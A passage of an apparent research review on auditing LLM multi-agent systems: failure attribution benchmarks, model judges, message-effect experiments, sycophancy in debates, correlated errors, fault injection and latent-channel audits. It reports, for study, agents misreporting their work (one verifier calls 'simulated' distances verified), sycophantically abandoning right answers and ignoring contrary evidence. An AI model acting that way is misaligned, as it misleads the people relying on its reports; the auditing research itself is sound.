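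Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. Their system marks where an error enters, which steps only pass it on, and whether any agent corrects it. It searches separately for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress, because these loops need not follow any flow of information. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and a model then judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

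Liao and colleagues report step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on the long runs of Who&When and 4.40 points above it on the short ones. Who&When has only 58 long runs, so the gain on those amounts to two runs.

Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to identify the decisive step from the hidden states of small open models. On the short runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step at most 14 percent of the time when prompted, while a probe found it 48 percent of the time. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the decisive step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30 percent.

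They conclude that models hold more information about the failure than their answers express. They may be right, but the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark. A probe could have learned where in a trace the labelled step usually falls. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 37 percent with a probe, which is hard to explain by the model understanding the failures. Auditors also can't use this method on closed models, because they can't read the hidden states.

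### Whether there is one decisive step

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer, which Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had led to the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the marked steps, 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, 27.8 percent by two, and 56.1 percent by only one.

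Careful experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. In the paper's example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another considers it acceptable to start by writing code. They blame different steps because they have different ideas of how a good run would have gone.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, though. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no rule for choosing. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to name one step under a fixed definition. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures, but a shared rule seems to remove some of the disagreement.

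The rule is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another agent responsible for checking facts misses it, the researchers blame the checker, because the run could still be saved until the check failed.

In the lamp example, the coordinator asks for the stock figure to be checked, so the failure is still avoidable after step 2. The stock agent misses that chance at step 4, which makes step 4 decisive. The method that picked the wrong step under Zhang and colleagues' definition would have been correct under this one. If a separate agent had done the checking, the two definitions would also attribute the failure to different agents.

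If we took "inevitable" literally, we would place the blame even later, because the buyer agent could always have checked the database before ordering. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting only the chances that an agent's role requires it to take. Their rule therefore depends on clear roles, which two agents from different companies may not have.

The counterfactual definition has a more basic problem when two messages cause a failure together. Suppose the shop again needs 30 lamps, has 10, and is expecting no delivery. The stock agent reports 20 in stock, and a delivery agent reports that 10 more are on the way. The coordinator adds these up to 30 and orders nothing. Correcting the messages would change the outcome as follows:

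| Corrected message | Lamps ordered | Lamps on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Stock figure only | 10 | 20 |
| Delivery figure only | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 30 |

Neither correction saves the run by itself, so the definition finds no decisive error, although both messages are plainly wrong.

A failure can also have more than one decisive message. Suppose a payment needs the approval of two agents, and both approve it by mistake. Either agent could have stopped the payment by refusing, so both approvals are decisive, and the rule assigns blame to whichever came first. If the agents work in parallel, the order may depend only on which one finished sooner.

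An auditor can handle such cases by testing corrections in pairs and reporting both messages. A trace of 30 steps has 435 pairs, so it makes sense to start with messages that fed into the same decision.

A missing message is even harder to identify as the cause, because the trace contains no step to correct. In Reid and colleagues' game console example, the pricing agent raised prices and the inventory agent placed large orders, and neither told the other. A message from either might have prevented the loss. Unless their instructions made one of them responsible for sending it, a benchmark that requires blaming one agent and one step would force an arbitrary choice. An auditor can describe the failure more accurately as a missing exchange between the two.

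The labels are also less factual than the formula makes them seem. Liao and colleagues report that experts assigned the Who&When labels by judging what would have happened, without reruns, and that their own system relies on a model's judgement in the same way. A single rerun would not show whether a correction made the difference, because a system of language models may succeed on the second attempt with nothing corrected.

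### How far to trust a model judge

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label most of their traces. On traces that the experts had also labelled, the model matched 94 percent of their labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94 percent is less impressive than it sounds because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The reported error rates imply that only about 16 percent of the possible labels applied, so a judge that marked every failure mode absent would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

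The model found 77 percent of the faults that the experts had marked, and about 17 percent of the faults it reported were false alarms. Its prompt contained examples that people had labelled. Without them, it found 62 percent of the faults and kappa dropped to 0.58. An auditor using such a judge should therefore label some traces by hand first, to provide examples and to measure the judge's errors on that system.

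Judges can also disagree about the same run. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models a system's final response, the correct answer and the same definitions of failure, but the models still differed about the details of what had gone wrong. Runs often end without any error message, so the software may not help settle the disagreement.

In and colleagues recommend using this disagreement. They ask for several attributions and rank the steps by how many attributions name each one. They compare this ranking with the experts' ranking using nDCG, which is higher when the steps marked by more experts are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On long runs, a ranking from three Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributions scored 0.44, and a ranking from one attribution each by GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50. A random ranking scored 0.13.

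They conclude from such results that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. The change of measure makes this hard to judge, because a ranking can earn partial credit, unlike a single named step. Their advice to combine models from different families is better supported, because both versions used three answers.

Longer traces make the decisive step harder to find. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, all five large models had lower step accuracy on the long runs than on the short ones. Some decline is expected, since the long runs have about three times as many steps. But agent accuracy rose for four of the five models, possibly because the long runs come from a fixed team with distinct roles. The two sets of runs also differ in tasks and systems, so length may not explain the whole difference.

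The judge's accuracy also depends on where the error occurs. In TraceElephant's runs from the system with a fixed team, the judge found 8 percent of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the trace, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 52 percent of those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late mistake often appears near the evidence that contradicts it. An auditor can therefore expect a model judge to miss most early misunderstandings.

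### Logging what each agent read

A judge also needs to know what information each agent received. In the lamp example, the messages alone aren't enough to determine whether the stock agent misread the database or accurately reported a wrong entry. The auditor also needs the database result that the agent received.

Who&When records what agents wrote, but not the full input behind each message. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of its runs, developers can't reliably identify the cause from such a log. TraceElephant stores the complete input for every step, including the task, earlier messages and any text that the software added. It also stores metadata, such as each agent's instructions and tools and the design of the system. The researchers then withheld parts of this record from the judge:

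| What the judge could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs, without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 76 percent higher accuracy is the rise in step accuracy from 17 to 30 percent, or 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say that missing information affects step accuracy more than agent accuracy. This is true in relative terms, but agent accuracy changes by nearly as many percentage points.

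Being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy further, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, and left agent accuracy almost unchanged. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. In ordinary use, an auditor may not have that answer and may know only that a customer complained.

If a buyer's auditor does not have the supplier's records, the supplier's side of the exchange is close to the case in the last row of the table, except that the auditor cannot be sure every output is there.

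## Measuring how a message changes the receiver's answer

To learn whether its agents' messages do more good than harm, a company needs to know more than which step caused a single failure. It can run the system with and without messages and compare how often the final answer is right, but a message can correct one agent's wrong answer and lead another to change a right one, and the two changes cancel out in the total. An agent that gets a second attempt may also notice its own mistake without reading anything new, so a system in which agents revise their answers after each message can improve even if the messages are worthless.

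Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, separate these effects with an experiment they call Independent-Communicate-Revise, or ICR:

1. Three agents that run on the same model answer a question without seeing each other's work.
2. The software stores each agent's reasoning, answer and hidden states, and reuses these records unchanged in every test.
3. It forms all six ordered pairs of a sender and a receiver, and gives the receiver one message made from the sender's record.
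4. The receiver, which still has the question and its own first solution, gives a revised answer. No other agent sees this answer.
5. In a control run, the receiver gets the same chance to revise, but its prompt states that no message is available.

Because the first answers stay the same, a lucky first attempt can't make one kind of message look better than another. The researchers use the correct answers only to select questions and score the results.

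The table covers 120 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark that at least one of three Qwen3-4B agents initially answered incorrectly. "Full text" is the sender's written reasoning and answer. StateBridge passes on hidden states, and LatentMAS passes on a KV cache. The last four columns count the receivers that were right after revising their answers.

| Before the message | Pairs | No message | Full text | StateBridge | LatentMAS |
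|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 116 | 8 | 93 | 63 | 81 |
| Receiver right, sender wrong | 116 | 114 | 49 | 83 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 436 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Both right | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Total | 720 | 185 | 196 | 200 | 178 |

With full text, 11 more receivers ended up right than with no message, a net gain of 1.5 percentage points. The messages led to 85 more corrections, but they also led 65 receivers to abandon a right answer they would otherwise have kept. When both agents were wrong at first, receivers found the right answer 11 times by themselves and only twice after reading another wrong solution.

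### Correction, preservation and selectivity

ICR's two main measures come from the first two rows. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of pairs in these rows, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the numbers of receivers in them that were right after revising. The correction rate (CR) is how often a correct sender puts a wrong receiver right. The preservation rate (PR) is how often a correct receiver stays right against a wrong sender:

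$$CR = \frac{k_1}{n_1}, \qquad PR = \frac{k_2}{n_2}$$

For full text on MedQA, CR is 93/116, or 80.17 percent, and PR is 49/116, or 42.24 percent. The selectivity index is the average of the two rates:

$$SI = \frac{CR + PR}{2}$$

A receiver that always copies the sender corrects every mistake in the first row and loses every right answer in the second, so CR is 1, PR is 0 and SI is 50 percent. A receiver that never changes its answer has a CR of 0 and a PR of 1, which also gives 50 percent. The same is true of a receiver that copies at random with probability *p*:

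$$SI = \frac{p + (1 - p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A receiver scores above 50 percent only if it changes its answer more often when the sender is right than when the sender is wrong. On MedQA, the receiver scored 61.2 percent with the full text and 52.6 percent with no message.

The index gives both rates equal weight, which is reasonable for three copies of one model but not for agents of unequal ability. Suppose exactly one of two agents is right, and the sender is the one who is right in 80 percent of cases, perhaps because it has better tools. If the MedQA rates carried over, receivers would be right in 0.8 × 80.17 + 0.2 × 42.24 ≈ 73 percent of cases with full text and in 58 percent with StateBridge, although StateBridge has the slightly higher selectivity index (62.9 percent). A receiver that always copied the sender would be right in 80 percent. A company should therefore weight the two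 rates by how often each situation occurs in its own system.

### Longer messages persuade in both directions

Li and colleagues ran the 4B model on three more benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). They also tested a condition in which the receiver saw only the sender's final answer. Each cell gives the correction rate and then the preservation rate, in percent:

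| Message | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 98 | 8 / 93 | 13 / 92 | 14 / 96 |
| Answer only | 39 / 80 | 39 / 63 | 39 / 71 | 56 / 63 |
| Full text | 80 / 42 | 81 / 35 | 51 / 52 | 75 / 47 |
| StateBridge | 54 / 72 | 69 / 45 | 39 / 74 | 64 / 52 |
| LatentMAS | 70 / 33 | 58 / 46 | 60 / 47 | 61 / 51 |

On GSM8K, overall accuracy barely reflects these differences. Li and colleagues estimate that it ranged from 94.68 to 94.79 percent across the revision conditions, a spread of 0.11 points, while preservation varied by 27.17 points among the conditions with a message. All three agents were right from the start on 1,225 of the 1,319 questions, so exactly one agent was right in only about 2 percent of all pairs. The researchers ran only about a tenth of the pairs and extrapolated the rest, so the 0.11-point spread was not measured directly.

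Sending the sender's full reasoning instead of only its answer raised correction by 12 to 42 points and lowered preservation by 16 to 38. On MedQA, 23 of 116 receivers that started with the correct answer abandoned it when they saw only a wrong answer, and 67 did so when the wrong answer came with an argument. The prompt had told them to change their answer only if they found a concrete error or better-supported evidence, and never just because they had received a message. The small model evidently often failed to find the flaw in a wrong argument.

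Sending only the answer may simply reduce how often receivers change their answers. To check this, the researchers calculated the effect of delivering the full text in a random share of cases, chosen to match the preservation rate of answer-only messages. On MedQA that share was about a third, and the expected correction rate was 31 percent, compared with 39 percent for the answer alone. The difference was within the margin of error on MedQA and the other three benchmarks.

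Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were similar. On MedQA, it corrected 77 percent and preserved 47 percent with full text, compared with 32 and 86 percent with the answer alone. On GPQA-Diamond, it corrected 70 percent and preserved 44 percent with full text, compared with 51 and 66 percent with the answer alone.

A small programming test shows why the no-message control matters. Receivers with a wrong program, paired with a correct sender, fixed it in 21 of 28 cases after reading the sender's full text and in 16 with no message. Without the control, the 21 fixes would overstate the message's effect.

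### Latent messages and instructions to verify

ICR's records suggest that LatentMAS's latent messages probably conveyed something about the sender's answer, rather than merely disturbing the receiver's model. With these messages, 217 of the 720 MedQA receivers switched to a different valid answer, and 207 of those 217 chose the sender's. With no message, 27 switched, 11 of them to the sender's answer. But receivers followed the sender's answer almost regardless of whether it was right, and selectivity was only 51.3 percent.

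StateBridge mostly fell between answer-only and full-text messages, possibly because it takes its hidden states from the end of the sender's response, where the final answer usually appears. Its best result was with the 8B model on MedQA, where selectivity reached 68.5 percent, 9.8 points above the answer alone (with a margin from 0.7 to 18.6). With the same model on GPQA-Diamond, none of the four kinds of message was clearly better than no message.

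The researchers then gave the 4B receivers stricter instructions. A receiver had to test each claim in the message against the question, without comparing it to its own earlier answer, then test its own reasoning in the same way and decide by the claims that survived. Correction and preservation rates, again in percent, changed as follows:

| Benchmark and message | Ordinary instructions | Verification | Change in selectivity |
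|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, full text | 80 / 42 | 57 / 67 | +0.9 |
| MedQA, StateBridge | 54 / 72 | 28 / 85 | −6.5 |
| MedQA, LatentMAS | 70 / 33 | 44 / 78 | +9.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, full text | 75 / 47 | 55 / 61 | −2.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, StateBridge | 64 / 52 | 51 / 70 | +2.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, LatentMAS | 61 / 51 | 44 / 75 | +3.1 |

In every case, receivers became harder to persuade, whether the message was right or wrong. Only the changes in selectivity for StateBridge and LatentMAS on MedQA exceed the margin of error, and they go in opposite directions. The instruction seems worthwhile where a right answer being spoiled is worse than a correction being missed, but it didn't generally help receivers tell right messages from wrong ones.

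Instructions to recalculate helped more in the split-view puzzles of Sun and colleagues, where each agent had facts that the other lacked. In ICR, all agents see the same complete question, so a message can add only reasoning. This limits how far the results apply to the shop, where the buyer agent can't work out the supplier's stock level by reasoning. Preservation might be even lower there, because the receiver would have less to check the message against.

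The experiment also covers only two small models from one family, both far less capable than the strongest models of 2026. The receiver gets a single message and cannot ask a question back. The latent channels are adapted from their original designs. For example, LatentMAS usually passes caches along a chain of agents, but here it passed one cache between two agents that had both already answered.

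### Several messages, one source

When a receiver hears from many agents, it may treat their agreement as evidence. Suppose three agents tell the shop's coordinator that 20 lamps are in stock. Their agreement is strong evidence if each agent counted the lamps, but if all three read the same message from the stock agent, the coordinator has only one observation. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that this common source gets harder to recognise as agents summarise and pass on each other's reports.

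*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when groups of three agents began split two to one and became unanimous after discussion, they usually settled on the majority's answer. Later rounds brought few changes. An auditor who sees only the final votes might count the third as additional evidence for that answer, although the third agent may have added no evidence of its own.

A group can also agree because its agents started with the same bias. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority view after discussion often matched what the underlying model answered when asked directly, even though the agents had begun with different evidence and positions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that when a model answers the same question repeatedly without any communication, one plausible wrong option can attract most of its answers. An auditor therefore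 needs a no-message control for groups too, because a shared mistake doesn't show that one agent persuaded another.

### Sycophancy in debates

Language models also tend to agree too readily, which is called sycophancy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied it in five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. For questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, they measured how often the debate failed to end with every agent agreeing on the right answer, which they call the disagreement collapse rate.

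Two copies of Llama answering common-sense questions had a collapse rate of 86 percent. The rate would have been about 50 percent if they had always settled on one of their answers by tossing a coin. The measure also counts debates that never reached agreement, so the wrong agent didn't necessarily win 86 percent of the time. The pair answered 83.7 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 85.0 percent for one copy alone. Adding a third copy lowered the collapse rate to 49 percent, and adding a judge instead lowered it to 41 percent. Debates with a judge can't end unresolved, because the judge has to pick an answer.

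Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy for agents abandoning right answers, because agents with higher sycophancy scores did so more often (a correlation of 0.902). However, GPT-5-mini produced those scores by reading the debates and looking for agents that had changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a partner's wrong one already fits much of that description, so some of the correlation was to be expected.

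They then assigned the agents personalities on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but the best and worst of the 45 combinations differed by less than two points on the common-sense questions. The researchers recommend mixing agreeable and independent agents. But when Qwen was paired with Llama on the common-sense questions, two troublemakers did best, and the top result among dozens of combinations is partly due to chance.

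Claiming that others agree can also sway a model. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested this with prompts that contained three opinions and a closing line stating how many supported an answer. Larger claimed majorities did not always have more effect, which the paper attributes to plausibility, since "3 out of 3" matched the opinions shown and "100 out of 100" did not. An agent's summary that "everyone agrees" could therefore influence the next agent separately from any argument in the summary.

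### The same agents with and without messages

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, applied the no-message control to whole groups. They combined four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with five prompting styles to create a pool of 20 agents. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, first independently and then in four arrangements that let them read each other's answers. The middle columns of the table are for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The last column shows how much each arrangement raised the correlation between two agents' errors across all benchmarks.

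| Arrangement | Who reads what | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Added correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | One agent reads all the others | 23% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Tree | Agents above the bottom level each read two others | 31% | 8% | 0.07 |
| Debate | Every agent reads all first answers | 26% | 11% | 0.12 |
| Chain | Each agent reads all earlier ones | 32% | 9% | 0.18 |

In the chain, 31.73 percent of the agents that had been right on their own became wrong, yet average accuracy rose by 0.62 points because few agents were right to begin with. The published rates imply that about 215 of every 1,000 independent answers were correct. Of those, 32 percent (68 answers) became wrong, while 9 percent of the other 785 (about 74 answers) became correct.

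These losses overstate the harm done by messages. In the hub arrangement, every agent except one answers without reading any messages, but 23 percent of right answers still turned wrong. Most of that must be ordinary variation between runs. Subtracting the hub's rate from the chain's 32 percent leaves a loss of about 9 percent of right answers due to the chain's messages.

On GSM8K, the same comparison favours communication. Agents changed about 6 percent of right answers to wrong ones in both the chain and the hub, but corrected 55 percent of wrong answers in the chain and 25 percent in the hub. A maths solution is probably easier to check than a popular misconception, which several models may have learned from similar text.

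Even without messages, two agents with different models and prompts had an error correlation of about 0.35, where 0 means that one agent's errors tell us nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always fail together. Some of this presumably comes from hard questions that most agents get wrong. Using the same model added about 0.10 and the same prompting style only 0.01, so giving copies of one model different roles does little to make their errors independent. (The figure for models is uncertain, because the same analysis gives a shared model almost no share of the explained variation.)

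A standard formula shows what such correlations do to a vote. If *N* agents all have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average is about as informative as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. For 15 agents with a correlation of 0.35, this gives 2.5. Adding 0.18 for the chain brings it down to 1.8. Fifteen matching answers from a chain may therefore be worth less than two independent ones.

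When agents answered GSM8K questions independently, the most popular answer was right more often than its share of the vote suggested, because agents that were wrong tended to give different wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a program to estimate confidence from how the agents depended on one another, with and without communication, instead of from the vote alone. The program scored 83.6 at telling right group answers from wrong ones, where 50 is chance, compared with 73.5 for the best earlier method. Adding the no-communication comparison raised the score by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the gain came from other parts of the design. The program also needs training questions with known answers, which an auditor of business tasks may not have.

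### Planting an error

In these experiments, the wrong messages came from the agents' own mistakes. With fault injection, a method from software testing, an auditor plants the error instead, for example by changing "10 lamps" to "20 lamps" in one message. The auditor then compares how often the task fails with the original message and with the altered one. Recording whether any agent questions the figure is also useful, because a company is likely to miss a failure that produces no warning.

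The result depends on where the auditor plants the error as well as on how the agents are connected. In a group of 15 with the arrangements above, an error could reach this many other agents:

| Arrangement | Planted in | Agents it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent's answer | 14 |
| Chain | Last agent's answer | 0 |
| Debate | Any first-round answer | 14 |
| Hub | An ordinary agent's answer | 1 |
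| Tree | An answer at the bottom level | 3 |

A test that always alters the first message will make the chain look more fragile than one that picks a position at random, where the average reach is 7. Reach also doesn't measure damage. If a company acts only on the hub's answer, an error in that answer can do harm without reaching any other agent, and the same may be true of the last agent in a chain.

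Agents can also fail when a correct message reaches them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, most from the Who&When benchmark. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify distances noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

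No person checked a sample of these annotations, and contradictions are easier to spot once the outcome is known. The annotated runs also include no successful ones, so they can't show how often agents use such evidence when a run succeeds. In 25 of the benchmark's 58 long runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the lead agent and that the surrounding software, not an agent, had then produced the final answer. An auditor should therefore check that an agent wrote the final answer before trying to find out which message influenced it.

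If an agent did write the evidence, the auditor can plant a correction in the trace instead of an error. The auditor reruns the agent that ignored the evidence, keeping the same context but adding a short, separate message that repeats the evidence just before the decision. If the agent changes its answer in most runs, the original evidence was probably lost among other text. If it doesn't, making the evidence more prominent won't be enough.

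## Testing what latent messages carry

It is harder to plant an error in a latent message than in text, because nobody knows which of the message's numbers to change. The auditor can still replace the whole message with another and check whether the receiver acts differently. Earlier work on much simpler agents shows why examining the message alone is not enough.

### Signalling without listening

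*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling by the sender from positive listening by the receiver. Communication requires both. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening if its behaviour depends on the messages it receives.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game by trial and error. In each round, both agents saw the same randomly drawn payoffs, exchanged messages, and then chose an action. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated how much an agent's message *m* revealed about its next action *a*:

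$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

This quantity, which they call speaker consistency, is 0 if the message reveals nothing. It is 0.69 if the message always gives away which of two equally likely actions will follow. The agents' messages did reveal their actions, but they revealed just as much when the software replaced every message with a random one before delivery:

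| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random replacement before delivery | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The network's design caused this effect. Each agent computed its action and its message from the same layer, which had learned to separate situations by the action they called for. Even an untrained message output reflected this difference. The effect mostly disappeared when the messages came from a separate network.

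In 89 percent of the games with two actions, and almost all of those with eight, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver's choice. The messages were redundant because each agent could predict the other's action about as well from the payoffs alone. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, notes that agents in several other studies also settled on strategies that only looked like communication.

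Deleting a message doesn't reliably test whether the receiving agent uses it, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the original message contained nothing useful. Replacing the message with a real one about something else is a better control.

### The Zhang and Emu audit

Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu apply these ideas to language models in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They tested LatentMAS, in which agents running on the same model pass on their KV caches. Their software replaces the message after the sender finishes it and before it reaches the receiver. The receiver's prompt, model and way of choosing tokens stay the same, and only the part of its cache that came from the sender changes.

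The receiver answers each question in four settings:

- with no message
- with the current-example message, which the sender produced for this question
- with an other-example message, which the sender produced for a different question from the same test and which has about the same length
- with a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for this question with a matched amount of computation

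Zhang and Emu define five measures. In the formulas, *M* is the message, *P* is the receiver's probabilities for the next token, and *U* is its average accuracy:

| Measure | What it tests | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | Whether the message contains information about the sender | $I(M;X)$ |
| Positive listening (PL) | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions | $\bar D(P_{\text{current}}, P_{\text{none}})$ |
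| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | Whether it matters which message the receiver gets | $\bar D(P_{\text{current}}, P_{\text{other}})$ |
| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | Whether content about this question improves accuracy | $U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}$ |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | Whether a separate sender improves accuracy | $U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{self}}$ |

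*I* is mutual information, the same kind of quantity as speaker consistency. *X* is a fact about the sender, which in this audit is mainly whether its own answer was correct. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the bar denotes an average over questions.

The overall effect of a message on accuracy splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + CAG$$

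The part in brackets is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong question. For Qwen3-4B on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, the split is

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

If the receiver solved 90 percent of the problems without a message, it would solve 83.83 percent with messages about other problems and 89 percent with the right messages. Receiving a message lowered accuracy, but the relevant content recovered most of the loss. An auditor who saw only the one-point drop might conclude that the receiver had ignored the messages.

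For Qwen3-8B, both parts had the opposite sign:

$$+1.67 = +3.96 - 2.29$$

Taken at face value, this would mean that the larger model benefited from having a message but did better when the message was about a different problem. The sample was small, however, as it was throughout the audit:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Overall effect | Effect of other-example message | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
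| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K with the 4B model, the 95 percent confidence intervals for both parts exclude zero. On MATH-500's competition problems, the interval for the 4B model's CAG runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the true gain could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. The 8B model's interval includes zero, as do all the intervals for ARC-Challenge's science questions.

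With 40 questions and one run, an overall gain of 10 points is four more correct answers. The 8B model's SSG on MATH-500 was also 10 points (interval 2.50 to 20.00). The receiver's own message therefore helped no more than silence, while messages about other problems raised accuracy by 8 points. This is hard to explain as communication, and chance may account for part of it.

The results with self-generated messages also weaken the clearest case on GSM8K, the 4B model, whose SSG was −2.00 points with an interval that includes zero. The content of the sender's message was useful, but the receiver may have been able to produce an equally useful message by itself. Zhang and Emu don't claim to have shown that any of the small effects are negligible. That would require an interval entirely within one point of zero, and none of their published intervals for CAG or SSG was that narrow.

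### When the receiver needs the message

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), a larger audit, suggests that the results depend on what the receiver already knows. As in the payoff games, a message can contain plenty of information and still be redundant.

They first created a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender read four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up signal word. The receiver saw only a signal word and four names, and had to choose the name that went with it. In three runs of 500 questions each, Qwen3-8B got this many right:

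| Cache from the sender | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The right facts | 500, 500, 500 |
| Facts that could not answer the question | 126, 122, 117 |
| Facts from another question | 53, 60, 53 |
| Zeros | 8, 11, 8 |

When the cache held facts that couldn't answer the question, the receiver did about as well as random guessing. When it held facts from another question, the receiver did worse, because in about 64 percent of cases it chose the option that was correct for that other question. This is strong evidence that the receiver used the content of the cache. Four other models showed the same pattern, though Mistral-Nemo-12B got only 84 to 86 percent right with the correct cache.

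Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver has the whole question: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and the medical benchmark MedQA. They tested seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model, with 2,500 answers per condition. Replacing the right cache with one for another question changed accuracy by at most 1.52 points. In all seven combinations, they could rule out an effect of more than 2.8 points, a limit they took from the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS.

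The MedQA results also show why zeros are a poor control. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache for another question lowered it by only 0.4. An auditor who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the cache's content was valuable.

These figures make the reversal between the two models in Zhang and Emu's smaller audit look less meaningful. On GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found that the right content gave the 4B model a gain of 1.52 points and the 8B model none, while Zhang and Emu found differences of +5.17 and −2.29 points. The set-ups differ, but both of Cheng and colleagues' results are closer to zero.

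A latent message may fail to deliver information that the receiver needs. In the same name-matching test, KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, raised accuracy by about 9 points over mismatched caches. Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache for another model, showed no detectable transfer of the facts. The test put Cache-to-Cache at some disadvantage, because its developers designed it for two models that have read the same question. Cheng and colleagues accept that the system's published gains may still be real.

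### Agents without latent thoughts

Adding agents also adds prompts and computation, so a gain over a single agent doesn't show that the latent messages helped. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, separated the two by keeping the prompts of LatentMAS's planner, critic and refiner in the cache but leaving out their latent thoughts, the hidden states that they feed back to themselves and pass on. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent, was:

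| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Several agents' prompts, no latent thoughts | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| LatentMAS | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| LatentMAS without its alignment matrix | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Zeros in place of latent thoughts | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Agents that write text | 80.6 | 83.0 |

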